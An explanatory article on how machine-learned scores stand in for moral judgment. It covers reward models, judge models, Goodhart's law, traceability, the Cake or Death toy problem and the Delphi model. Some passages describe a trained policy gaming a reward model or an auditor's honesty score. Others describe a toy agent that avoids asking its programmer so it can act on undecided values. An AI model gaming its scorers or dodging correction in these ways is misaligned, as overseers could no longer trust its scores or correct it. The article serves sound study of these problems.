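# Learned Scores as Stand-ins for Moral Judgment of Agents, and How Such Scores Can Be Traced

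## How a moral assessment becomes a number

A moral score is a number or grade that stands in for a moral assessment of an action, a policy or an agent. Machine-learning models now produce many such scores. Some rate how acceptable an action is, some serve as rewards for good behaviour when an AI system is trained, and some grade a finished system for honesty or harm. The subject overlaps with machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral behaviour into machines. Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in 1987.

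A proxy is the quantity that someone measures or optimises, and the target is what that quantity should stand for. For example, a thermometer reading is a proxy for body temperature. Everyone agrees what body temperature is, so people can settle a dispute about a reading with a better thermometer. With a moral score, people often disagree about the target as well as the score itself.

### Four ways to score one act

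In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) held that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose is right to break the promise if doing so would let them help the victims of an accident. Two "prima facie duties" conflict here, one to keep promises and one to relieve distress. A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that counts for or against it, and that would settle whether the act is right if no other morally significant feature were present. Ross took the general duties to be self-evident, but he considered the verdict on a particular act only a probable opinion, because no principle leads from the duties to the conclusion that the act is right on the whole. He compared this to judging a poem, since nobody deduces a poem's overall beauty from a list of its beauties and defects. Any method that assigns a number to the broken promise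 therefore has to get from the duties to an overall verdict, a step for which Ross believed there was no principle.

A programmer can set the number with a hand-written rule. Suppose the rule gives minus 2 for breaking a trivial promise and plus 9 for relieving serious distress, so that an act that does both scores plus 7. Anyone can see from the rule why the act got that score. But the programmer has to choose the weights, and Ross gives only rough guidance about them. According to the encyclopedia entry *William David Ross* (2010), he held that the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to do good, and that promises in general outweigh the promotion of the general good. A simpler rule that allows no exception to promise-keeping, which is how Ross read Kant, makes it wrong to break the promise even to relieve serious distress. Another simple rule, which counts only the good produced, gives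 a tie whenever keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, though Ross would not have hesitated to keep the promise in that case.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. To train one for moral judgment, its builders collect short descriptions of acts, ask people to label each one acceptable or wrong, and adjust the model's weights until its outputs match the labels. For the broken promise it might return 0.9. That number estimates how likely a person from the labelling pool is to call the act acceptable, not how right the act is. An act can score 0.9 whether nine in ten people find it barely tolerable or admirable.

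A reward model learns from comparisons. The standard method, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, starts with a person who sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer, so that it returns a single number r for each answer. They then fit those numbers to the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

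P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any difference in scores into a probability, and a difference of zero into one half. Suppose the prompt describes the accident and asks what to do. Answer a, "stop and help, and ring your friend afterwards", scores 2.0, and answer b, "keep your appointment", scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts that a person will prefer a with probability 0.82. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the person chose a and about 1.70 if they chose b. If they chose b, the training step moves the two scores closer together.

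The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would also give 0.82. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself. No zero point separates right from wrong, and both answers might be terrible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that developers should test a reward model on unseen comparisons and on the behaviour it leads to, and should not read its raw score as an absolute utility. The method also tends to lose information about how much is at stake. Annotators sometimes rate answers from 1 to 5, but Lambert reports that the usual practice is to reduce the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected". If everybody prefers a polite refusal to a curt one, and everybody prefers a rescue to a death, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two sets of choices the same way.

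The last method is to ask a judge model, which is a language model prompted or trained to grade text or behaviour. It could receive the story of the broken promise with a question such as "How well did this person treat everyone involved, from 1 to 10?" and return an 8 with a paragraph of reasons. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) notes that judges commonly either choose between two answers or mark one answer against set criteria. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt for choosing between two answers. The prompt asks for a short comparison and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and it instructs the judge to disregard the answers' order and length.

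Instructions of that sort do not always work. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 judge models. Raw agreement overstated the judges' ability to discriminate by 33 to 41 percentage points compared with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. An older bias toward long answers had almost disappeared, but position bias, the tendency to favour an answer for its place in the order, remained and was often masked by high consistency. A judge that always picks the first answer, for example, will give identical verdicts every time someone repeats the test. Consistency is therefore no evidence of validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure.

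### Describing, rewarding and grading

Most of the trouble with moral scores begins when something starts to depend on them. A score that only describes what people think has done its job if it matches their verdicts, and its errors stay where they are. (Whether such a number can also express a claim about what is right is a separate and older question.)

The score can also be used as a reward to train an agent. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number for it, and becomes more or less likely to do the same again. The system being trained is called the policy because it can be viewed as a rule for choosing actions or outputs. Suppose the policy writes the two answers about the accident, and the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, for an average of 1.25. The first is 0.75 above average and the second is 0.75 below, so the training algorithm adjusts the policy's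 parameters to make answers like the first more likely and answers like the second less likely. The algorithm repeats this over thousands or even millions of batches of prompts. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original model.

The update uses only the number. If the reward model scored the first answer highly because it mentions a phone call, the policy will learn to mention phone calls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train an agent. A reward model that predicts comparisons well may still produce a worse policy.

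Grading a finished agent carries some of the same risk as training on the score, even though no training step follows the grade. A developer who tests ten versions of an agent and releases the one with the highest honesty score has also selected on the score, though more weakly than training does. If the developer knows the test in advance, the selection may have begun long before the grading.

### Goodhart's law

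This problem is generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. The version most people quote is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means something people aim at, and "measure" means what is elsewhere called the proxy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the slogan combines.

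*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy. If the score is M = G + noise, where G is the true goal, then picking the highest M selects both for high G and for noise that happens to be high. For example, a prize for the kindest act of the year goes to a kind act whose raters happened to be generous. If G and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an act that scores 4 points above average has an expected G only 2 points above average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable. It is also the mildest form of Goodhart, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, since one can use Bayesian statistics to work out how far to discount a high score.

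*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for high proxy scores leads to cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a scorer might learn from everyday favours that more self-sacrifice is better, and then give its top score to a man who starves himself to feed his neighbour's dinner guests. This failure is hard to predict because the scorer may have been accurate on every case in its training data.

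In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy does not bring the goal closer. For example, considerate people apologise more, so a trainer might teach an agent to apologise without making it any more considerate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its score then yields longer answers of the same quality.

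*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. For example, a company might learn which phrases raise an auditor's honesty score and have its sales agent use them while misleading customers. The policy itself can also be the second party. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged its models too weak for such strategies and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

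Manheim and Garrabrant say that how badly a proxy fails depends on how much optimising power someone directs at it, which is why using a score for training tests it more harshly than using it for description. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analysed the same simple model, M = G + error, and showed that the distribution of the errors matters too. When the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that huge errors are rare but much less rare than huge values of G, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scores. A moral scorer that is slightly wrong about everything may therefore be safer to optimise than one that is nearly always right but occasionally wildly wrong, because a strong optimiser will find the wild errors.

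### Three meanings of "traceable"

When a score goes wrong or looks odd, people want to trace it. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses "traceability" broadly, to include how a system worked, how its makers created it, and for what purpose. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for how things relate to one another, and uses "provenance" for where a thing came from. For moral scores, it helps to separate an explanation of how the score arose, a justification of the verdict, and a record that lets someone else check it.

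Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe a bank whose model estimates the risk that an applicant will default. A standard technique explains the estimate by splitting it into contributions: a base value of 0.4, plus 0.2 for low income, plus 0.3 for two recent defaults, minus 0.1 for a stable job. The total of 0.8 is over the bank's threshold, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant can now see which factors produced the estimate, but not why a low income should count against anyone. That would take a justification, which Tajouri and colleagues define as reasons that aim to make the decision acceptable. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) describes an explanation as giving the actual reasons for a decision and a justification as giving good reasons, and adds that the two very often diverge in machine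 learning.

A record, by contrast, consists of what somebody kept. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) lists what an agent should store about each task: the relevant state of the world when it decided, the options it considered and took, and the results. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets a stricter standard. A record is sufficient if it is true and if someone with only the record and its cited material can explain the decision, see its limits, re-derive it (or see why nobody can) and challenge it. A sufficient record may still document a wrong decision. No mechanical check on the record can establish that it is true, because a false record can pass every such check.

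A score can be understandable, defensible or checkable without being the other two. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a hypothetical algorithm for allocating donor organs that is simple and fully transparent. It weighs all the accepted factors properly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Everyone can understand why the car lowers a patient's score, but nobody can defend it. If the hospital also threw away the patient's data, nobody could check the score either.

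The classifier's 0.9 for the broken promise can be justified by Ross's reasons even if nobody knows how the network reached it or saved the input. A score can also have a record without an explanation or a justification. If a developer stores a reward model and every answer it scored, a second developer can recompute each score exactly without knowing why "keep your appointment" got 0.5 or whether that score was justified. A similar gap occurs in practice. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under European law to give their reasons for restricting content, and 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule.

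Judge models make it easy to confuse justifying a verdict with explaining it, because they write out reasons along with the grade. The reasons may well justify the verdict, but it is doubtful that they explain it if the verdict flips when the two answers are swapped. In that case the order helped cause the verdict, and reasons that discuss only kindness and accuracy leave that cause out.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. For example, doctors used paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, and an appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave without asking for the judge's true motives. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* concedes that people often give justifications in place of their actual reasons, but argues that explanations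 of machine decisions should meet a higher standard and be faithful to the process that produced them. Trust without explanation depends heavily on the model being reliable, and a justified verdict doesn't show that it is. If the classifier approved of the broken promise because the description contained the word "accident", it reached a justified verdict by a worthless method, and it will also approve of someone who breaks a promise to film an accident. Testing can expose that fault if someone thinks to include such a case, but a policy trained on the classifier's scores may come across it without anyone's help.

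## A single number as the standard of right action: the "Cake or Death" problem

In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) use a reward to define right action, though a developer can steer an agent with a reward without making that claim. Their ideal ethical agent maximises a single "true" ethical utility function, which gives a number for every action in every situation. The agent cannot observe this function directly and has to learn about it from people.

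They tried the idea on Cake or Death, a toy problem from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake, kill three people, or first ask a companion who knows the answer.

### Working through the problem

Abel and colleagues write the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing the whole state of its environment. There are three states. In *cake*, baking is ethical. In *death*, killing is ethical. The third state, *end*, means that the problem is over. Baking or killing leads to *end*, while asking leaves the state as it was and reveals it to the agent. The rewards are:

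| State | Bake a cake | Kill three people | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cake* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *death* | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With a probability of 0.5 for each of the two starting states, the three policies have these expected values:

- Bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then do what the answer favours: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

So the best policy is to ask, which Abel and colleagues consider sensible.

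Getting an agent to ask the programmer what is right is harder than it looks. The first agent in Armstrong's original post, *Cake, or death!*, judges its future actions by its present, undecided values. It values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so asking, which leads to either with equal probability, is worth 1. Killing without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Armstrong's repaired agent values each outcome as it would after hearing the answer, which makes asking worth 2. But this agent also fails if it can predict that the programmer will say "cake", because asking is then worth only 1 and the agent does better by staying undecided and killing three people. Abel and colleagues avoid both failures by making the ethical function a hidden fact about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't change by refusing to ask.

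Half the time, their agent still expects to kill three people. In the state *death*, killing earns 3 and nothing else earns anything, so killing is right by the only standard in the model. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, point this out, though they allow that the example may be a bare possibility or a deliberate joke. Even if it is a joke, the calculation would stay the same if the words "bake" and "kill" were swapped throughout. It shows that the agent will find out what the function rewards and do it, but gives no evidence that the function is moral. Nobody can justify the 3, although anyone can trace it to a line in the paper.

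The sizes of the rewards matter as well. Suppose the agent can't ask and is 70% sure that killing is wrong. Baking is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and killing is worth 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, so it kills. It would bake only if it were more than 75% sure. One reason it kills is that a wrongful killing isn't penalized but scores 0, the same as a cake that nobody should have baked. The other is that three deaths under one moral view count for three times as much as a cake under the other. If the designer had scaled down the rewards of the view that favors killing by a factor of ten, the 3 would be 0.3 and the agent would bake. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* observes that one can add up the rewards of rival moral theories, weighted by one's confidence in each, only if they share a scale, and that it is often unclear how to create one.

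Asking carries no penalty in this problem. In a second toy problem, where a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, Abel and colleagues subtract 0.5 for asking a question. With that penalty, and ignoring any discount for delay, the agent in Cake or Death would get 1.5 whether it asked first or killed immediately, so it would have no reason to prefer asking. Abel and colleagues regard this sensitivity to the penalty as an advantage, since an agent that weighs the harm of gathering information would not perform horrible medical experiments to find out whether they are unethical. But it also means that a small penalty for asking can cancel the benefit of finding out whether to kill three people.

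### Which moral words a reward can express

Knoks and Slavkovik approach the problem through metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other normative theories presuppose. They sort normative words into four main classes. Suppose someone can either buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying is a *reason* to give. Giving may be *better* than buying the ticket, and it may be *required*. Someone who gives because most doctors have brown eyes does what is required, but does not respond to the situation in a *fitting* way.

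| Class | Typical words | What they describe | Can a reward express them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required, forbidden | Actions | No |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better, neutral | Actions and comparisons between them | Yes, as "good in a respect" |
| Fittingness | justified, appropriate | An agent's response to a situation | No |
| Reason-based | reason for, reason against | How a fact bears on an action | Awkwardly |

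The last column follows mainly from rewards coming in degrees. A reward can be 1 or 3 or 2.7, but an action is either required or not, so no reward can mean "required". Reasons also come in degrees, but they differ in kind, as a promise and an injury do, and it is doubtful that one can always add them up. There are also usually several reasons for and against an action, whereas a reward function supplies one number. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward is closest to an amount of goodness or badness in some respect, and they find it strange that actions could be good in only one respect.

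Killing came out as *right* in the state *death* because the rewards were combined with an instruction to maximise. On this reading, an action is right if it belongs to the policy with the highest total reward. An action with a negative reward can therefore be right, as when the robot outside the burning room receives −0.5 for asking a question that prevents a worse mistake. But maximising also makes the least terrible option right when every option is terrible, and all but the best option wrong when every option is fine. Many people would say that every option is forbidden in the first case and permitted in the second.

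Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the agent maximises *expected* reward, whereas the moral standard in the model is the reward itself. By that standard, killing at once in the state *death* is just as right as asking first. The agent asks only because it is uncertain, so they call it incidental that its policy is also moral. This seems a little harsh, since anyone who is unsure what is right can only act on what they believe. Knoks and Slavkovik credit Abel and colleagues with keeping a separate ethical function, because without one there is nothing to measure the agent's morality against. They contrast this with a Pac-Man agent that other researchers trained not to eat ghosts. Its supposedly ethical policy came from rewards that mixed game points with penalties, so no score in the system was a moral one.

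### Comparisons leave the line undrawn

In Cake or Death, a reward of 0 at least marks an action that the ethical function does not favour. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such zero, because comparisons determine its scores only up to an added constant. If annotators prefer "kill three people" to "kill four people", the first answer may well get a positive score.

This causes practical trouble when a system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that such a system returned more than twice as many unacceptable answers when it chose from 32 candidates instead of 1. They addressed this by letting annotators reject every answer on offer and setting the score for rejection at zero. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything,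 so a positive score means the answer is acceptable. With a threshold tuned for caution and the option to return nothing, their system cut the failures by 70%.

The zero separates what annotators will tolerate from what they won't. Rho and Lee expect this threshold to vary with the prompt, because people tolerate small errors in a story that they would not tolerate in a factual answer. If annotators would accept something forbidden, the model will learn to give it a positive score.

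### What a sum hides

Knoks and Slavkovik use an example from the philosopher Peter Singer to show what one number leaves out. You have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and you can keep the promise only by letting a child drown. You are required to save the child. That verdict is *overall*, meaning that it takes everything relevant into account. The child's danger and the promise are *contributory*, meaning that each counts towards the verdict without settling it. The danger outweighs the promise, but the promise still explains why you owe your friend an apology.

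Suppose a reward function gives 100 for saving the child and minus 2 for breaking the promise, for a total of 98. Another rescuer had no dinner plans but ruined a pair of shoes, which also counts as minus 2. Both rescues score 98, so an agent that kept only the totals could not tell which rescuer should apologise. A designer could fix this by adding a reward for apologising after a broken promise, but would still have to foresee everything else that an outweighed duty can give rise to, such as a duty to rearrange the dinner or to pay for the friend's taxi.

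Explaining the verdict also requires the parts. It was right to save the child because the child was going to die. To explain why that is a reason, a utilitarian would point to the bad consequences and a Kantian to respect for persons, but both can accept that it is one. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore favour systems that can explain overall verdicts by contributory reasons, and such systems do not have to settle which moral theory is true.

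### Separate rewards for separate values

The obvious way to keep the parts is to give the agent a vector of rewards, one for each moral consideration. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks several values from highest to lowest. The agent first does as well as it can on the top value, then on the second, and so on. In the drowning case, it would store 100 for the child and minus 2 for the promise separately, so anyone could look up which value it had sacrificed.

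A vector can also express some standards that a single reward cannot. Suppose a robot alternates forever between two patients who share a supply of medicine. It should treat exactly one of them, and either will do, but treating both exhausts the supply and treating neither wastes it. No reward that depends only on the current patient and action can make exactly the two acceptable policies optimal. If treating only the first patient and treating only the second are both optimal, then treating and not treating must be equally good at each bedside, so treating both or neither is optimal too. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general rule that a policy mixing the actions of two optimal policies must itself be optimal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already proved that such gaps exist in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). The gap depends on the robot's lack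 of memory, since a single reward could express the standard if the state included whom the robot had treated before.

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves a problem of this form with two rewards and two minimum levels. In terms of the robot, each treatment earns 1 on the first reward and minus 1 on the second, and doing nothing earns 0 on both. A policy is acceptable if its first total is at least 2 and its second is at least minus 8. When each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the first totals are:

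| Policy | First total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Treat neither patient | 0 | No, below 2 |
| Treat only the first | about 5.3 | Yes |
| Treat only the second | about 4.7 | Yes |
| Treat both | 10 | No, the second total is −10 |

Miura proves that for any collection of acceptable policies, some set of rewards and minimum levels can pick it out, provided that the policies involve no randomness and that no acceptable policy leads to the same conduct as an unacceptable one. The minimum levels separate permitted policies from forbidden ones, which a graded reward could not do alone. But the proof starts from a list of acceptable policies, so somebody has to make the moral judgments before the rewards and minimum levels can be found.

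The design with ranked values has a different problem, which is that its ranking is the same in every situation. Philosophers generally think that how much a consideration matters varies with the case. Saving a child's life outweighs a promise to meet someone for dinner, but a promise to bring insulin to a diabetic friend outweighs helping a stranger by lending an umbrella. Knoks and Slavkovik also object that the design counts the agent's own achievement as an ethical value. If achievement ranks above some moral value, the agent will sometimes give up that value to get its job done.

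Designers who prefer weights to rankings can use an algorithm to find the weights. In a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) applied one such algorithm to a simulated delivery robot that sometimes has to rescue people from a river. The algorithm finds the smallest weight on moral rewards that guarantees ethically optimal behaviour. In one version of the simulation, the weight was 1.95. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, it rose to 2.2, though drowning had become no worse. The weight depends on the map, so it doesn't measure how much a life matters.

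### Learned rules with priorities

Dargasz's own proposal, the reason-based artificial moral agent or RBAMA, takes the moral decision away from the reward altogether. It builds on *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), which used the philosopher John Horty's logic of default rules to filter an agent's actions. A default rule links a fact to an obligation that holds unless something more important overrides it. The robot's world has a narrow bridge, and it needs two rules:

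1. If there is a person on the bridge, do not push anyone off it.
2. If there is a person in the water, rescue them.

At each step the agent lists the morally relevant facts, finds the rules that apply, and checks whether it can satisfy them together. If it can't, it follows the rule with higher priority, or picks one at random if neither has priority. When the chosen rule sets a goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes control. When the rules only forbid actions, a filter blocks those actions and the agent continues its delivery.

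The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge". If the judge disapproves of an action, it returns an obligation and the reason for it, such as "rescue" and "there is a person in the water". The agent adds that rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules it had been following. This feedback is much more informative than a number, and the learned rules are easy to inspect. An overridden rule stays in the agent's rule set and could be the basis for an apology, although the agent does not make any.

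Dargasz taught the agent to put rescue first and tested it over 1,000 episodes. The agent delivered its parcel every time and rescued somebody in all 631 episodes in which anyone fell in. It also pushed someone off the bridge in 44 episodes, the same number in which it had detected a conflict between its two duties. An agent trained on a weighted sum of rewards did better on the same map. It made every delivery, rescued somebody in all 874 episodes in which anyone fell in, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the bridge to clear and still reach the swimmer in time.

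Dargasz replies that the second agent had merely memorised its training world, including how long people take to drown and where they fall in, and that a judge who doesn't know these facts is right to put rescue first. The reply has some merit, since the second agent would go to the usual spot and wait for somebody to fall. But some of the reason-based agent's conflicts seem to come from its design, which equates the duty to rescue with the single action that its rescue network selects. Pausing for one step therefore counts as a breach, although on this map a short pause would have satisfied both duties.

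The fixed priority also makes the agent ignore probabilities. Dargasz placed it in the dilemma 1,000 times, with a 50% chance that a collision would knock the person off the bridge and a 10% chance at each step that the swimmer would drown. It completed 761 rescues and pushed 456 people. When the chance of drowning was 30%, it still put rescue first, but completed only 413 rescues and pushed 450 people. Dargasz sees this consistency as a strength because a tiny change in the odds should not reverse a moral decision, but concedes that a large change perhaps should. The weighted agent was not tested this way because the method for computing its weight does not work in worlds with chance events. It is therefore still unknown whether rules handle uncertainty better than weights.

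Rewards are also still used. The rescue network learned from a reward for getting people out of the water as fast as possible, so it goes to the nearest person first. The judge expected it to start with whoever fell in first. The rules explain why the robot went to the river, but not why it saved the nearest person first.

The soundness of the rules depends on the judge. In the experiments, the judge was a program with rules that Dargasz had written, which he admits fits poorly with the aim of building a moral agent without deciding in advance what is right. Dargasz would like people to take over the role, but worries that a judge who follows public opinion would make morality a matter of popularity. He suggests involving ethicists and starting from principles that many moral theories share. Abel and colleagues had left the same question open nine years earlier in the Cake or Death paper.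 They considered making one person responsible for everything the agent learns, or having the agent maximise some combination of everyone's preferences. The second option needs a common scale for different people's preferences, the same kind of scale that was missing for comparing one cake with three deaths.

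## Delphi: a model trained on people's moral verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced Delphi, a model that follows public opinion, as Dargasz worried such models would. Delphi takes a short description of an everyday situation and predicts how people would judge it. It works much like the classifier that scored the broken promise 0.9, but also returns a few words such as "it's rude". The Allen Institute for AI put a demo online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. A later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), compared Delphi with newer models and added a second system with explicit rules.

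### Where the 1.7 million judgments came from

Jiang and colleagues call their training data the Commonsense Norm Bank. It draws on five existing datasets:

| Dataset | What people judged | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Actions, by means of rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" | 1.5 million |
| Moral Stories | Moral and immoral actions in short stories | 144,000 |
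| Social Bias Frames | Whether social media posts are offensive | 28,000 |
| ETHICS | Short, clear-cut scenarios | 21,000 |
| Scruples | Which of two actions is less ethical | Left out of the journal version |

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a detailed critique of Delphi, that all five include text from Reddit. For three of them, much or all of the text came from "Am I the Asshole", a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly.

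The 1.7 million figure overstates how many separate verdicts people gave, because software could turn one rule of thumb into several training items. For example, from a single rule, Delphi was trained to agree with "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and to disagree with "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". Other items combined an action with a situation, or turned a statement into a question. ETHICS and Social Bias Frames gave each item only one of two labels, so Jiang and colleagues took the accompanying words from a handwritten list. The word "bad" in Delphi's answer "it's bad" may therefore come from that list rather than from an annotator.

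Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. An earlier project had trained T5-11B on common-sense questions to produce a model named UNICORN, which Jiang and colleagues trained further on the Norm Bank. They started from UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on common sense. For example, a person has to know about electricity to see what is wrong with telling a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

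Delphi has two main modes. In yes/no mode, the user enters a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi agrees or disagrees and adds a few words. In free-form mode, the user describes a situation, and Delphi returns a short phrase and classifies the situation as good, bad, or discretionary (up to the person).

Delphi's verdicts change with context. In its best-known answers, it returns "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. It also labels throwing a ball "okay", throwing a metal ball "dangerous" and throwing a meat ball "rude". Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test how well Delphi handles added context. Its verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the researchers also counted the size of the shift.

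### What 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 items it had not seen in training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. By this measure, 92.8% of Delphi's answers were plausible, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

In these now-dated results, GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, and GPT-4 reached 79.5% without any. Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI systems need to be taught morality explicitly. But Delphi had trained on items from the same datasets in the same formats, so part of its lead may come from training on the sort of answer the test required. On a related measure, training on 0.1% of the Norm Bank gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for training on all of it.

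"Plausible" is also a lenient standard, since a crowdworker could accept both "it's okay" and "it's kind" for the same favour. One of Jiang and colleagues' automatic measures merges the good and discretionary classes, so it doesn't distinguish an admirable act from one that is merely allowed. More importantly, 92.8% is the rate at which crowdworkers accepted Delphi's answers, so if most of them share a mistaken view and Delphi reproduces it, that counts as a success.

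The figure is also weak evidence of how Delphi handles questions the public might invent. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi returned "reasonable" for spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, "okay" for $15,000 and for $15 million, and "wasteful" for $15 billion. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers from it fairly easily, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

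Jiang and colleagues later measured some of these biases. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi got 1.3% of them wrong. It did worst on poor and homeless people and on people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. Among political groups, it made errors about libertarians and Republicans, which is at most a faint sign of a political leaning. The researchers then had annotators correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public demo. Adding these corrections to the training data lowered the error rate to 0.7%.

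Rewording the statements to say that people *should* have each right helped more, reducing the original Delphi's error rate from 1.3% to 0.2%. Some of the errors may therefore have been accurate descriptions of a world in which poor people often can't exercise their rights. Jiang and colleagues still counted them as errors because they assumed for this test that everyone has every right in the Declaration. That assumption is sensible, but it is a moral standard rather than a finding about what crowdworkers think.

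### The critique by Talat and colleagues

Talat and colleagues doubt that the Norm Bank is consistently about morality. Delphi returned "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant, which are both questions of health. It also returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a question about a religious rule. Even "should I do my homework?" can be a question about the rules, the asker's goals or the asker's desires.

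Jiang and colleagues reply that they included both moral norms and social conventions because, according to recent work in moral psychology, no coherent line separates them. This is a fair defence of including manners, but it doesn't cover the soy milk example. Someone who drinks soy milk despite an allergy is being unwise, but breaks neither a moral norm nor a social convention. Anyone who uses Delphi's class labels as scores can't tell unwise acts from norm violations.

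Talat and colleagues also object that a few words of text leave out context that can change a moral verdict. They cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. The bear examples are only a partial answer, because Delphi can take the child into account only if the user realises that the child matters and mentions the child.

Another objection is that Delphi hides disagreement. In an earlier response, *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) wrote that majority votes among three crowdworkers had set the labels in the Norm Bank. The journal version makes clear that those votes graded Delphi's answers, and the 2022 critique no longer makes the claim. But the general worry remains. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call an act acceptable and 40 call it wrong. A well-trained model would give the two verdicts probabilities of 0.6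 and 0.4, but if it returns only the likelier verdict, it will return "it's okay" every time. When Jiang and colleagues tested their later system with rules, they reported disputed cases separately from those on which all five annotators agreed, but a majority vote still determined the correct answer to the disputed ones.

Talat and colleagues also deny that the average opinion is a good guide to what is right. They mention a contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight came very close. Someone could check the ox's weight, but Talat and colleagues see no such fact for moral opinions to converge on. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit those views. Societies have given up past prejudices partly because people argued against the majority. Nobody can argue with Delphi, and Talat and colleagues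 call the result "populism without democracy".

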